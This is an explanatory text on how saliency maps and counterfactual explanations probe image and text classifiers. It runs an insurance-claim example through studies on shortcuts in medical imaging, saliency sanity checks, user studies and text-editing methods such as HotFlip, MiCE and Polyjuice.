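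Oueslati and colleagues train a diffusion model on portraits labelled with attributes such as "smiling" or "young", and build in a layer that predicts those attributes. A user switches one of these named concepts on or off, and the model redraws the picture while a mask protects regions that the classifier's gradient marks as irrelevant. The method reversed slightly fewer decisions than an earlier diffusion method (97.9% against 99.8%), but changed pixel values by 31% less on average. To use it, the insurer would first have to label thousands of photographs for features such as rust, old dents and reflections, and the explanation could not include a reason missing from those labels.

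The method is also less able to produce combinations that are rare in its training data. When the researchers tried to add beards to women, the classifier accepted the result in 74.8% of cases with the earlier method and 1.3% with theirs. They present this as staying faithful to the data, and it does prevent some absurd pictures. But it could be a drawback for a claimant with an unusual car, because the generator might not produce a picture that would have passed, even if one exists, when few such cars were in the training set.

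| Method | What it needs | Test images | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luu and colleagues | The classifier's gradients, a heat map, Stable Diffusion | Three pairs of similar animals | 98–100% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | The classifier's features and final weights, a generator trained for that classifier | Digits, clothing, blood cells | 99–100% |
| Oueslati and colleagues | Labelled concepts, a diffusion model trained on them, gradients for the mask | Portraits | 97.9% |
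| Zeng and colleagues | The classifier's gradients, one generator per image collection | Portraits, chest X-rays | 99.9–100% |

The last column shows that finding a valid counterfactual for an image is no longer the hard part, but it does not rank the methods, because the tasks differ and an adversarial example would also count as a success. Computing time is not the hard part either. FiRe produced 1,000 small portraits in 6.37 minutes, after its generator had been trained once for between 8.5 and 20.4 hours on four graphics processors. An insurer with a large stock of claim photographs could do this. However, all four methods need access to the classifier's internals, so a claimant or an outside expert could not run them without the insurer's cooperation.

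### Why images suit these methods

Colour values are continuous for practical purposes. A slightly paler patch of rust is still a picture of rust, so a program can follow the gradient in small steps and each intermediate image should still make sense. When a variable isn't continuous, the same method can produce meaningless values, as it did with the law-school model when the search assigned a student a race of 0.3. Words can't be changed in small steps of this kind.

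Images also have local structure. Neighbouring pixels mostly belong to the same object, so 50 superpixels can replace 150,528 numbers and a mask can confine an edit to one door. A generator can fill the masked area from its surroundings, since the paintwork around a dent largely determines how the undamaged door would look.

Finally, the insurer can show the change without having to name the feature that the network responded to. Zeng and colleagues' program erased pacemakers, a cue that a classifier may use as a shortcut, from X-rays, and anyone who compares the two pictures can see what was removed. The insurer could likewise send the claimant the original photograph beside one in which the door has no rust. The claimant would still have to guess whether the rust's colour, texture or extent made the difference, because the edit changes all three at once.

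## How reliable are explanations of image classifiers?

Heat maps and counterfactual pictures have helped researchers find serious faults in image classifiers, and experiments have confirmed some of those faults. These explanations are weaker evidence of why a classifier made a particular decision, which is what the claimant with the rejected photograph needs to know. Some heat maps hardly depend on what the model has learned, and some counterfactual pictures include changes to features that did not affect the decision.

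### Shortcuts in medical images

A classifier uses a shortcut when it relies on something that merely accompanied the right answer in its training data, like the word "portable" on the chest X-rays that Rudin describes. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports shortcuts in networks that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Developers had often taken the positive and negative images from different sources, so any difference between the sources also predicted the diagnosis.

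DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way and measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The networks scored above 0.99 on new images from the same sources as their training images, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from other hospitals.

Heat maps suggested a reason: they sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the picture and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the sources. To test their influence, the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image. The network's probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one half. As a control, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and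 only four raised the probability more than the marker swap did.

Testing at a new hospital would not have exposed every shortcut. Similar networks could predict a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front or back, almost as well at other hospitals as at those that supplied their training data. If either was correlated with COVID-19 in both places, a classifier could rely on it and still appear to work.

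Counterfactual pictures are better suited to features that a heat map cannot isolate, such as colour and texture. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, two of them consumer smartphone apps. For each classifier, a generator produced two versions of a skin photograph, one that the classifier scored as benign and one as malignant. Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of these pairs without knowing which version was which, and described the differences in their own words.

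For all five classifiers, the most common difference between the two versions was how dark the lesion was. The malignant version had the darker lesion, except for one classifier on one type of image, where the benign version did. Dermatologists also treat dark pigment as a warning sign. But the pairs often differed in the hair, texture or pink tint of the surrounding skin too. To test the effect of the tint, the researchers shifted the colour of 20,260 photographs by computer and ran the classifiers again. Making the photographs pinker moved one classifier's predictions towards "benign" and another's towards "malignant", as the dermatologists' notes had suggested.

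Colour is easy to change on its own, but the researchers had no reliable way to add or remove most of the other features separately, so they did not check those findings in the same way. Darker surrounding skin often pushed the classifiers towards "malignant", but the generator could not separate a darker skin tone from poorer lighting, so it is unclear which of the two influenced the classifiers.

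### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

An explanation of a model should change if the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps do. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps. Maps from some methods barely changed, although the network could no longer recognise anything. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map, still traced the outlines of objects. An insurer using such a method could send the claimant a clear outline of the dented door that had little to do with why the network rejected the claim.

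Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM, a popular method, both passed the test. Grad-CAM weights each feature in one of the network's last layers by its effect on the class score, then highlights the places where the features that raise that score were active.

Passing the weight-randomisation test shows only that a saliency map depends on the trained weights. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) repeated the test on two networks that classify chest X-rays. Randomising only the final layer produced Grad-CAM maps almost unrelated to the originals. They then asked whether the maps could warn of a wrong diagnosis.

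They examined 303,768 decisions per network, at the American hospital that supplied the training images, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false alarms. For each map, the researchers computed

E = (share of the highlighting inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest occupies)

An even spread of highlighting gives E = 1. If sensible-looking maps accompanied correct decisions, E would be higher for real findings than for false alarms. At the training hospital, the AUC for telling them apart by E was 0.484 for one network and 0.524 for the other, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. The networks' own confidence did better, at 0.646 and 0.660.

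Adding E to a confidence-based error detector never improved it noticeably. The results rule out an AUC gain of more than 0.011 for a detector calibrated at the training hospital. For one network, adding E made the detector worse in Hanoi. More concentrated maps were weakly associated with errors at the training hospital but with correct findings in Hanoi.

Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm, like a real finding, comes from strong evidence in the chest. For one of the networks, the values in the Grad-CAM map, before the method discards negative ones, add up to exactly a fixed multiple of the class score minus a constant. The map shows how the evidence behind the score is distributed across the image, so it is not an independent check on the decision.

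The study tested only how much the maps concentrated on the chest, and no radiologists used them. Other properties of a map might be more informative. Still, a claimant shouldn't take highlighting on the car door rather than the sky as a sign that the rejection was correct.

### Errors that the probe introduces

Covering part of a photograph with a patch can change the score regardless of what the patch hides. The random swaps in the COVID-19 study are one way to control for this. Every swap leaves a patch that doesn't match its surroundings, so to count as important, a marker has to change the score more when swapped than a mismatched patch usually would. An insurer that covers the rust with a patch could make the same comparison by covering many other parts of the car with patches of equal size.

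The COVID-19 researchers also drew their heat maps with Expected Gradients, which compares each X-ray with many real ones instead of a single blank image. This makes the result depend less on an arbitrary reference picture. But the method still runs the network on blends of two X-rays, which are also unlike ordinary images.

Image generators can edit a picture without covering parts of it with crude patches, but they can also introduce unintended changes. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built *RoentMod*, a program that adds a named disease to a real chest X-ray, and used it to test four diagnostic models. Adding one disease changed the models' scores for the others, often raising them. The researchers concluded that the models probably use signs of one disease as a shortcut to detecting another.

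Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited X-rays realistic, though the study included no real X-rays for comparison. The editing program also often enlarged the heart when the requested edit was a different condition. This happened in 92% of images with added lung fluid, where an enlarged heart is medically plausible, and in 35–50% of images for each of the other conditions. If someone adds a hernia and the classifier's score for an enlarged heart rises, the classifier may be right, because the program may have enlarged the heart too. If its score for pneumonia also rises, the classifier may still be relying on a shortcut, but the enlarged heart, rather than the hernia, could have caused the rise.

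The edited images still helped repair a model. When Cooke and colleagues trained a model on both real and edited X-rays, its AUC on images from outside sources improved by 1–11% for five of six diseases.

The dermatology researchers dealt with unwanted changes more directly. An earlier version of their generator could alter features that the classifier ignored, so they changed its training to discourage changes that did not move the classifier's score in the intended direction. They also compared the benign version with the malignant version, not with the original photograph. If the generator smooths the skin in every picture, both versions have smoother skin, so the researchers don't mistake the smoothing for a reason for the classifier's decision.

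Removing the separate generator doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) used an invertible network, which can run backwards to turn its internal features into a picture. They trained it to distinguish two kinds of abstract animal made of blocks. Its counterfactual pictures changed relevant features, such as the position of the legs, but also slightly changed the background colour, which had no consistent effect on the decision. Of 21 participants who mentioned the background change, 12 took it as evidence that the background mattered.

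### Judging a counterfactual picture

Developers of counterfactual explanations usually look for the closest realistic image that reverses the classifier's decision. They have become good at making these images realistic. In the retinal study *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, eye specialists could hardly distinguish generated images from real ones. This is evidence that the images are realistic, but the changes may still not reveal what the classifier relies on.

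*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is not enough for a counterfactual image to be realistic and close to the original image. It proposes three criteria, adapted from a 1993 list for explanations of expert systems.

Their first criterion is fidelity. The change must be plausible, and the classifier must respond to it strongly enough that the reversal does not depend on a small quirk in its score. Such quirks exist even among realistic pictures, and a search for the nearest reversal is likely to find one. The researchers therefore train a copy of the classifier, starting from different random weights, to imitate the original's outputs, and check whether the counterfactual also reverses the copy's decision. A counterfactual that exploits a peculiarity of the original weights will often fail this test.

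Understandability requires the change to involve few features, even if it alters one of them a lot. If a face is on the border between "smiling" and "serious", a small scatter of unrelated pixels may reverse the decision with the least total change. A clear change to the mouth is larger but tells a person more. The researchers measure this by

sparsity = 1 − (average change in the other features) / (largest change in any feature)

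Suppose a counterfactual of the car changes the rust by 0.8 and three other features by 0.1 each. Its sparsity is 1 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.875. If all four features changed equally, the sparsity would be 0.

The remaining criterion, sufficiency, requires several different counterfactuals, because a single one can miss other reasons for the decision. A classifier for blond hair changed its answer when the hair became darker, but also when the person gained a beard. Anyone who saw only the picture with darker hair would have missed the classifier's dependence on signs of gender. The researchers score the diversity of two counterfactuals as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their feature changes, so two pictures with the same changes score 0. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also recommends a diverse set, and notes that the qualities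 of a good counterfactual sometimes conflict.

Bender and colleagues built a method called SCE around these criteria. It searches using a smoother copy of the classifier, limits how much of the picture changes, and prevents each new search from repeating earlier changes. In one experiment, they trained a smile classifier on portraits to which they had added a mark resembling a copyright tag, placed so that it correlated with smiling. They compared SCE with three earlier methods that also use diffusion models.

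| Method | Decisions reversed | Reversals that also held on the copy | Classifier errors removed after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.25% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |

DiME seems successful by the first column, but only about 11 of every 100 attempts produced a reversal that held on the copy.

The second column may favour SCE, because SCE searches on one imitation of the classifier and the test uses another. The last column is less open to this objection. It measures how many errors disappeared after a simulated user used the counterfactuals to correct the training data. But the researchers gave this user the correct answers, which a real person might not know. SCE's advantage was also smaller on images of tissue samples, where it reversed only 53% of decisions and retraining removed 22% of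 the errors.

### Do the pictures help people?

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heat maps, 47 of which compared people's performance with and without them. Heat maps helped in 55.3% of those 47 studies, had no effect in 70.2% and did harm in 29.8%. The percentages overlap because one study can have several outcomes, and they do not measure how large the effects were.

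How much heat maps helped people depended heavily on the task. They helped most consistently when people had to discover that a classifier was biased, as with the wolves in snow. They rarely helped people classify images, whether of everyday objects or medical scans. In several studies, they made people more likely to accept a wrong prediction.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which 1,150 online participants tried to learn how a classifier behaves. They studied five images with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. While studying the five images, some participants saw heat maps, some saw uninformative maps and some saw no maps. Those who saw uninformative maps made worse predictions than those who saw none.

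In three experiments that Müller discusses, all with this kind of prediction task, heat maps helped people predict the outputs of a biased classifier and of one that distinguished two similar kinds of leaf. They did not help with a classifier that often confused two similar species of fox. A claimant who believes the insurer's network made a mistake is in much the same position as the people in the fox experiment.

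Less evidence supports counterfactual pictures. Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people for their main experiment with the block animals and analysed 192 valid responses. Participants had to decide which of five features mattered to the network. One group saw counterfactual pictures, and another saw a plain grid of 50 images sorted by the network's score. The counterfactual group answered correctly 84.5% of the time and the grid group 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. A third group saw examples with highlighted regions for concepts found automatically inside the network, and was correct only 32.2% of the time.

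Although the overall difference was small, counterfactuals helped people notice that the network used the animals' colour (82.3% against 59.2% with the grid) but made them worse at recognising that the background was irrelevant (79.0% against 95.8%). The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, which makes them weaker evidence than the overall result. Even so, an explanation method should have to outperform a simple display of examples, which takes far less work to produce.

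Medical specialists do not seem to gain much from heat maps either. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. They were right in 82.5% of cases on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanation, 31% were changed for the worse or otherwise incorrect. The review also reports that clinicians often rate heat maps as understandable and trustworthy, so their approval is a poor guide to whether the maps improve their decisions.

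*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Three radiologists read 912 images, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM heat maps. However, they always read each image first without the heat map and then with it, so the second look alone could have caught some of the errors.

### Where the model looked and what it found there

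Müller's review also notes that a heat map can show people which part of an image affected a prediction, but not what information the classifier took from that part. This distinction accounts for many of these results. Knowing where to look can be enough for some tasks. In one study, one kind of map helped experienced chess players choose their moves, although two other kinds made them do worse. In another, heat maps did not help people estimate the ages of faces, a task in which wrinkles are easy to find but estimating an age from them is much harder.

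For the fox classifier, the maps looked almost the same whether its answer was right or wrong. It could respond to the animal's face in both cases and still use the wrong features to tell the two species apart. Likewise, if the insurer's map highlights a patch on the door, the network might have responded to the rust or to a shadow there.

A counterfactual picture can narrow this down if it changes features the classifier uses. The insurer could then test each change separately, as the dermatology researchers did with pink tint. For example, it could recolour the rust to match the paint, leave the texture and shadow alone, and run the network again. A score below 0.5 would show that changing the colour was enough to get this photograph accepted, but other features might also have counted against it.

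## Why is probing harder when the input is text?

The insurer's other model, which scored the claimant's written statement at 0.55, also chooses only between "pay" and "reject", and an engineer can probe it in the same way as the photograph model. But the image methods rely on small changes and fairly neutral ways of hiding evidence, and both are rare in written language. Text methods can now produce fluent statements that reverse a classifier's decision, often within seconds. It is much harder to show that such a statement is the closest one to the original, or which of its changes mattered.

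### Deleting words

The text version of occlusion is called leave-one-out. An engineer deletes one word, runs the model and records how far the score falls:

importance of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Here x is the statement and f is the score for the class the model chose. Deleting each word in turn from a 200-word statement takes 200 runs, plus one on the original, about as many as the grid of grey squares needed on the photograph. If deleting "again" lowers the score from 0.55 to 0.48, "again" gets 0.07, and the claim would have passed without that word.

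Suppose the statement includes the sentence "The other driver had not stopped." Deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, so the model then scores a different account of the accident, not the same account with some evidence hidden. Deleting "had" leaves broken English, which is unlike the statements in the training data. Replacing a word doesn't solve the problem, because any replacement, even "something", has its own meaning and its own effect on the score. Some models have a special symbol that stands for a hidden word, but real claims do not contain it.

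LIME deletes many words at once, so its copies are even further from normal writing. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested LIME on 150 short texts. Classifiers built on BERT, a language model that developers often adapt to classify text, had labelled all of them correctly. Annotators marked the words that justified each label. The probability that LIME ranked a marked word above an unmarked one (the AUC) was 0.51 for the sentiment of film reviews, 0.34 for hate speech and 0.26 for ungrammatical sentences, where 0.5 is chance.

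Deleting a word from an ungrammatical sentence rarely repairs it, which may explain the last figure. But deletion can't be the whole explanation, because a version of SHAP also hides words, and it scored between 0.52 and 0.54 on all three tasks. The AUC also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, and a classifier may well rely on words that no annotator would mark.

### Confidence in leftover words

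Deletion also exposes a weakness in importance scores. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) uses a procedure called input reduction, which deletes the least important word from an input, recalculates the importance of the rest, and repeats this as long as the model's answer stays the same. The remaining words should be the ones the model needs.

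The shortened questions were mostly nonsense. One model answered questions about short passages. When "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, the questions shrank to 2.3 words. People who saw only the shortened questions scored 32 out of 100, compared with 81 for people who saw the full ones.

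Another question, about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, shows how this happens. The passage gave practice grounds for two teams. By the model's scores, "Broncos" was the least important word in the question, so the procedure removed it first. After that, the question had no definite answer, but the model's confidence stayed high. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, which they say arose because the model was never trained to give low confidence on meaningless inputs.

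The importance numbers were unstable too. In one question, removing a single word that supposedly hardly mattered changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. If the insurer's model behaves like this, the list of important words the claimant receives could depend on an unrelated word elsewhere in the statement.

Feng and colleagues then trained the models to be unsure when given only the words left over. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed, and questions shrank to an average of 5.0 words instead of 2.3. The improvement was smaller in a task that compares two sentences, from 1.5 words to 2.2. These models are older than BERT, so the exact lengths may not apply to current classifiers.

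### Steps that land between words

A gradient exists for text as well as for images. A network converts each word into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers, and the score varies smoothly with those numbers. But words occupy only isolated points in this space. The gradient may show that the score would fall if the embedding of "stopped" moved slightly in some direction, but the new point doesn't correspond to any word, so the insurer couldn't include it in a letter explaining the decision.

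One response is to accept such points. In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) change a text's internal representation instead of its words, because some attribute changes have no plausible counterpart in real text. A developer can use this to measure how much an attribute influences a classifier, but the claimant would receive a list of numbers rather than a reworded text.

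Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the gradient only to rank swaps between real words or characters. They represent each position in the text as a list with one entry for every item in the vocabulary: 1 for the item that is there and 0 for all the others. Replacing a with b at position i turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated effect of the swap is

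∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a)

where xᵢ(a) and xᵢ(b) are the two entries. J is the loss, a measure of error that grows as the model's support for "reject" weakens. One run of the model and one backward pass give this estimate for every possible swap at every position. Without it, as the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, the engineer would have to run the model once for each swap.

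Suppose each of the 200 words in the statement has 50 reasonable substitutes. There are then 200 × 50 = 10,000 ways to change one word, which would take ten seconds at a thousand runs a second. The number of ways to change two words is

(200 × 199 / 2) × 50² = 49,750,000

and testing them would take almost 14 hours. Changing three words allows about 164 billion combinations, or five years of computing. None of these figures includes inserting words, deleting them or changing their order.

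HotFlip avoids most of this with a beam search. It keeps a few of the most promising partly edited texts, computes a new gradient for each, and extends them by one more swap. With ten candidates and three swaps, this takes about 30 runs and as many backward passes. But the gradient describes the effect of a tiny step, and a swap is a jump to a different word, so the estimate can be wrong. The search also discards a pair of swaps if the first swap looks useless on its own. The engineer can check that the result reverses the decision, but can't rule out that a smaller edit would have done so too.

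Ebrahimi and colleagues designed the method to attack classifiers that process text letter by letter. In one news article, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P switched the predicted topic from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95%). People labelled articles altered this way almost as accurately as unaltered ones. Such an edit is valid and very small, but the claimant would learn from it only that the model is sensitive to typing errors.

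### Edit distance and meaning

A counterfactual search needs a measure of distance. For text this is usually the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) converts it to a similarity:

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

Suppose the claimant's statement includes the sentence "The other driver had stopped" and the engineer inserts "not". The edit distance, counted in words, is 1, so the similarity is 1 − 1/201, or about 0.995. If the claimant instead rewrites the whole statement in different words without changing any facts, the similarity could be close to zero. The measure can therefore rate a contradictory account of the accident as much closer to the original than a faithful paraphrase.

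A search that uses this distance will choose a one-word change that reverses the facts over a twenty-word change in style. That is a problem if the model rejected the statement for its style. The 2026 study therefore uses "minimal" only to mean preserving more of the original wording, and does not claim that its counterfactuals are minimal among all possible texts.

Researchers can also measure distance with a second model that turns each text into a list of numbers, where texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. This handles paraphrases better. But the second model is as opaque as the first, and a different one might rank the candidates in a different order, so the insurer's explanation could depend on which model it used to measure distance.

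### Hiding words and refilling the gaps

An engineer can have a language model fill the gap instead of leaving it empty. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) presents a method based on this idea. It would work as follows on the claimant's statement.

1. Before any explanation, train an editor, a language model that fills gaps, on past statements. Hide the words with the largest gradients and put the label, "pay" or "reject", in front of the text. The editor learns which words tend to go with each label.
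2. Hide part of the claimant's statement, again choosing the words with the largest gradients. Put "pay" in front and have the editor generate 15 versions.
3. Run the insurer's classifier on each version. Search for the smallest hidden share, between 0% and 55%, that produces a reversal.
4. If no version passes, keep the best three and repeat, for up to three rounds.

MiCE reversed every decision on 5,000 film reviews, changing 17.3% of the words on average. On a task that sorts messages by topic, it reversed 99.2% of decisions and changed 26.1% of the words. It did worst on multiple-choice questions about a passage, where it reversed 91.5% of decisions and changed 33.1% of the words. It took 15 seconds to edit an average film review of about 230 tokens.

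For a 200-word statement, 17.3% is about 35 changes. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee that all the changes in an edit are necessary. Testing every subset of 35 changes would take 2³⁵ runs of the classifier, about 34 billion. Undoing the changes one at a time would take only 35 runs and would at least expose some that did nothing. There are probably some, because the editor has learned what accepted statements usually look like and may add typical phrases that don't affect the classifier.

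A short edit can reveal what a classifier relies on. One favourable review ended with the rating "7/10", and changing it to "4/10" made the classifier label the review negative, although the text was still full of praise. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 edits that changed at most 5% of the words, and found that MiCE replaced some words, including numerical ratings, far more often than their frequency would predict. The classifier had learned to rely on the rating and could ignore the rest of the review. A claimant could understand an explanation like this at once, and would have good reason to object to the decision.

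The researchers also had versions of 76 reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the opinion. MiCE's edits were about the same size as theirs, but covered only 29.8% of the words that people had changed. Some difference is expected because the people were changing the review's meaning, while MiCE was changing the classifier's output. The low overlap also suggests that a single text can have several different short counterfactuals.

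Refilling can also improve feature attribution. Mihaila and colleagues have a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 versions of a text. The model leaves some words unchanged and refills the other positions, aiming to keep the label in half the versions and reverse it in the other half. A linear formula fitted to the classifier's scores then gives each word a number, as in LIME. Agreement with human annotators rose to 0.68 for film reviews, 0.63 for hate speech and 0.60 for ungrammatical sentences. A rival method that lets a language model paraphrase freely reached only 0.44, 0.48 and 0.39. Mihaila and colleagues explain that a free paraphrase changes vocabulary, syntax and tone together, so the formula cannot separate their effects.

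These gains are hard to interpret. The method is designed to hide words that people would expect to matter, such as strong expressions of feeling, and the language model that fills the gaps has learned from human writing which words those are. So part of the agreement with annotators may come from the language model rather than the classifier under study. The researchers also tested only short texts, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a 200-word statement.

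### A second model that writes the variants

Other methods have a language model write complete variants without consulting the classifier. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built *Polyjuice* by training GPT-2, an early text generator, on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. A user can request a type of change, such as negation or insertion, or mark the words to replace. From "It is great for kids", Polyjuice produces variants such as "It is not great for kids" and "It is great for no one". The classifier then scores the variants, and the user looks for ones that reveal how it makes decisions. Crowd workers judged 76–86% of Polyjuice's sentences, depending on the task, likely to have been written by native speakers.

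Such variants can contradict an explanation based on hiding words. Wu and colleagues examined a model that decides whether two questions are duplicates. In one pair, both questions asked how to help a friend with depression. SHAP gave "friend" in the second question a low weight, but replacing it with "woman" changed the model's answer. "In depression" had a high weight, but replacing it with "suicidal" did not change the answer. Hiding a word shows how the model responds to a gap, which may differ from how it responds to another word in the same place.

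Wu and colleagues also asked 13 graduate students to study this model with SHAP and to write variants of their own. The students then predicted the model's answers for variants that the researchers had selected because they conflicted with the SHAP weights. The students were wrong 45% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. In their own variants, they had mostly changed the words with the highest weights, so they learned little about the other words.

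A single variant can also mislead. Another model, which decided whether one sentence contradicts another, gave different answers for "is not looking" and "isn't looking" in one example, so it seemed to depend on how a negation was spelled. But when Wu and colleagues tested 895 examples, "not" and "n't" changed the answer equally often, in about 43% of cases. Replacing the first word with "no" changed it in 92.8% of the cases where the pattern applied. An insurer that found a similar oddity in one claimant's statement would need to test other statements before treating it as a general rule, though the oddity would still be real for that claimant.

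*TIGTEC* (2023), which describes another editing method, objects that Polyjuice has to learn from existing examples of counterfactuals, which many classification tasks lack. Newer language models can edit the text when instructed to, without such training. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, compared both approaches with methods that use the classifier's gradients. They explained BERT classifiers' decisions on 1,000 sentences from film reviews and 1,000 pairs of a question and a sentence that may or may not answer it.

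CLOSS, one of the gradient methods, uses a language model to generate plausible substitutes, then selects those with the most effect on the classifier. FIZLE prompts GPT-4 Turbo to make a minimal edit that reverses the label. In the guided version of FIZLE, GPT-4 Turbo first lists the words it identifies as important. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, so lower values mean more natural writing.

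| Method | Reviews: reversed | Reviews: similarity | Reviews: perplexity | Questions: reversed | Questions: similarity | Questions: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

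CLOSS reversed the most decisions on both tasks, while the language models wrote more natural text. GPT-4 Turbo did well on reviews, probably because the words that show a reviewer's opinion to a person also matter to the classifier. On the questions, it had to guess what the classifier relied on and was often wrong. Listing the important words first made it less successful. The insurer has access to the gradients and could use CLOSS, but an outside expert who could only run the model would be limited to the less reliable methods.

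A language model is much better at reversing a classifier's decision when it is told whether each edit worked. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) run the classifier on each edit, return failed edits to the language model with feedback, and stop at the first success. With three language models and seven forms of feedback, this reversed 96–100% of decisions on film reviews and 73–98% on the topics of news articles. It worked less well when the classifier had to judge the relation between two sentences. Editing the first sentence reversed 44–66% of decisions, and editing the second reversed 54–83%. No single word determines the answer in such a task. An insurer's classifier that responds to contradictions within a statement might be hard to probe for the same reason.

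Most of the improvement seems to come from repeated attempts rather than from the feedback itself. In a test with the smallest language model, trying again without feedback reversed 74% of the news decisions, compared with 31% for a single attempt with FIZLE. When the researchers told the model that some randomly chosen words were the important ones, the figure was 79%, about the same as with genuine attributions. A successful rewrite is therefore weak evidence that the words the feedback pointed to were the ones that mattered.

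Wang and colleagues also confirm that methods that reverse more decisions tend to change more of the text. The two settings that reversed 97.5% of the news decisions produced rewrites with an average similarity in meaning to the original of only 0.46. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports the same trade-off when language models write counterfactuals about their own decisions. In a small study with three participants and ten news articles, people preferred iFlip's rewrites to those of two earlier methods. The earlier methods often changed only some of the mentions of a person or organisation, which left the text inconsistent.

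Researchers who want to test one feature of a text now strictly control how the text is rewritten. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) requires the editing model to change nothing else, not even awkward phrasing, and allows it to report that an edit is impossible. A second language model judges every rewrite. Five automatic checks follow, including whether the gender markers match the requested change and whether the length is between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original. For mathematics problems with an added sentence of opinion, the edit only had to remove or replace that sentence, so it was exact. A controlled edit is harder when the feature is spread through more of the text. An insurer could change the time of an accident in a statement while altering little else, but could hardly change a nervous tone without rewriting most of the statement.

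### Is text harder in principle?

In some ways text is easier to probe than an image. Words are meaningful units, unlike single colour values. A text edit is also easy to state. "The review would have been negative with a rating of 4" shows what made the difference much more clearly than a picture of a repaired door.

Text classifiers also seem less vulnerable than image classifiers to changes that preserve meaning, at least when the changes are to whole words. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed HotFlip to replace words only with close equivalents, one or two swaps changed the label of 41 film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. The test used a small network and strict limits on the swaps, so it doesn't establish that such edits are always rare. But readers can see every changed word, whereas an image search needs extra steps to avoid changes that nobody can see.

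Unnatural inputs, such as a photograph with a grey patch or a sentence without a verb, are a problem for both image classifiers and language systems. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found networks that still classified small photographs confidently with 95% of each picture masked, when people could see nothing recognisable in what was left. Language models that fill in the gaps have reduced the problem of unnatural inputs for text, much as diffusion models have for images.

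The difference in search effort is also one of degree. Ross and colleagues note that language has far more possible edits than tabular data. Images have even more, with about 10^362,500 possible pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, compared with about 10^895 statements of 200 words from a vocabulary of 30,000. The image search is manageable only because the gradient can guide small changes to all the colour values at once. HotFlip recovers part of that advantage for text, and faster computers or better language models can make up for more of it.

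Text differs from images in kind because it can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps. An engineer can blend a rejected photograph gradually into an accepted one and stop almost exactly where the score crosses 0.5, but there is no gradual path from "stopped" to "had not stopped". Changing one word might move the score from 0.55 to 0.31, and there may be no statement in between that shows where the decision changes. Even a perfect search could then report only the nearest statement that exists.

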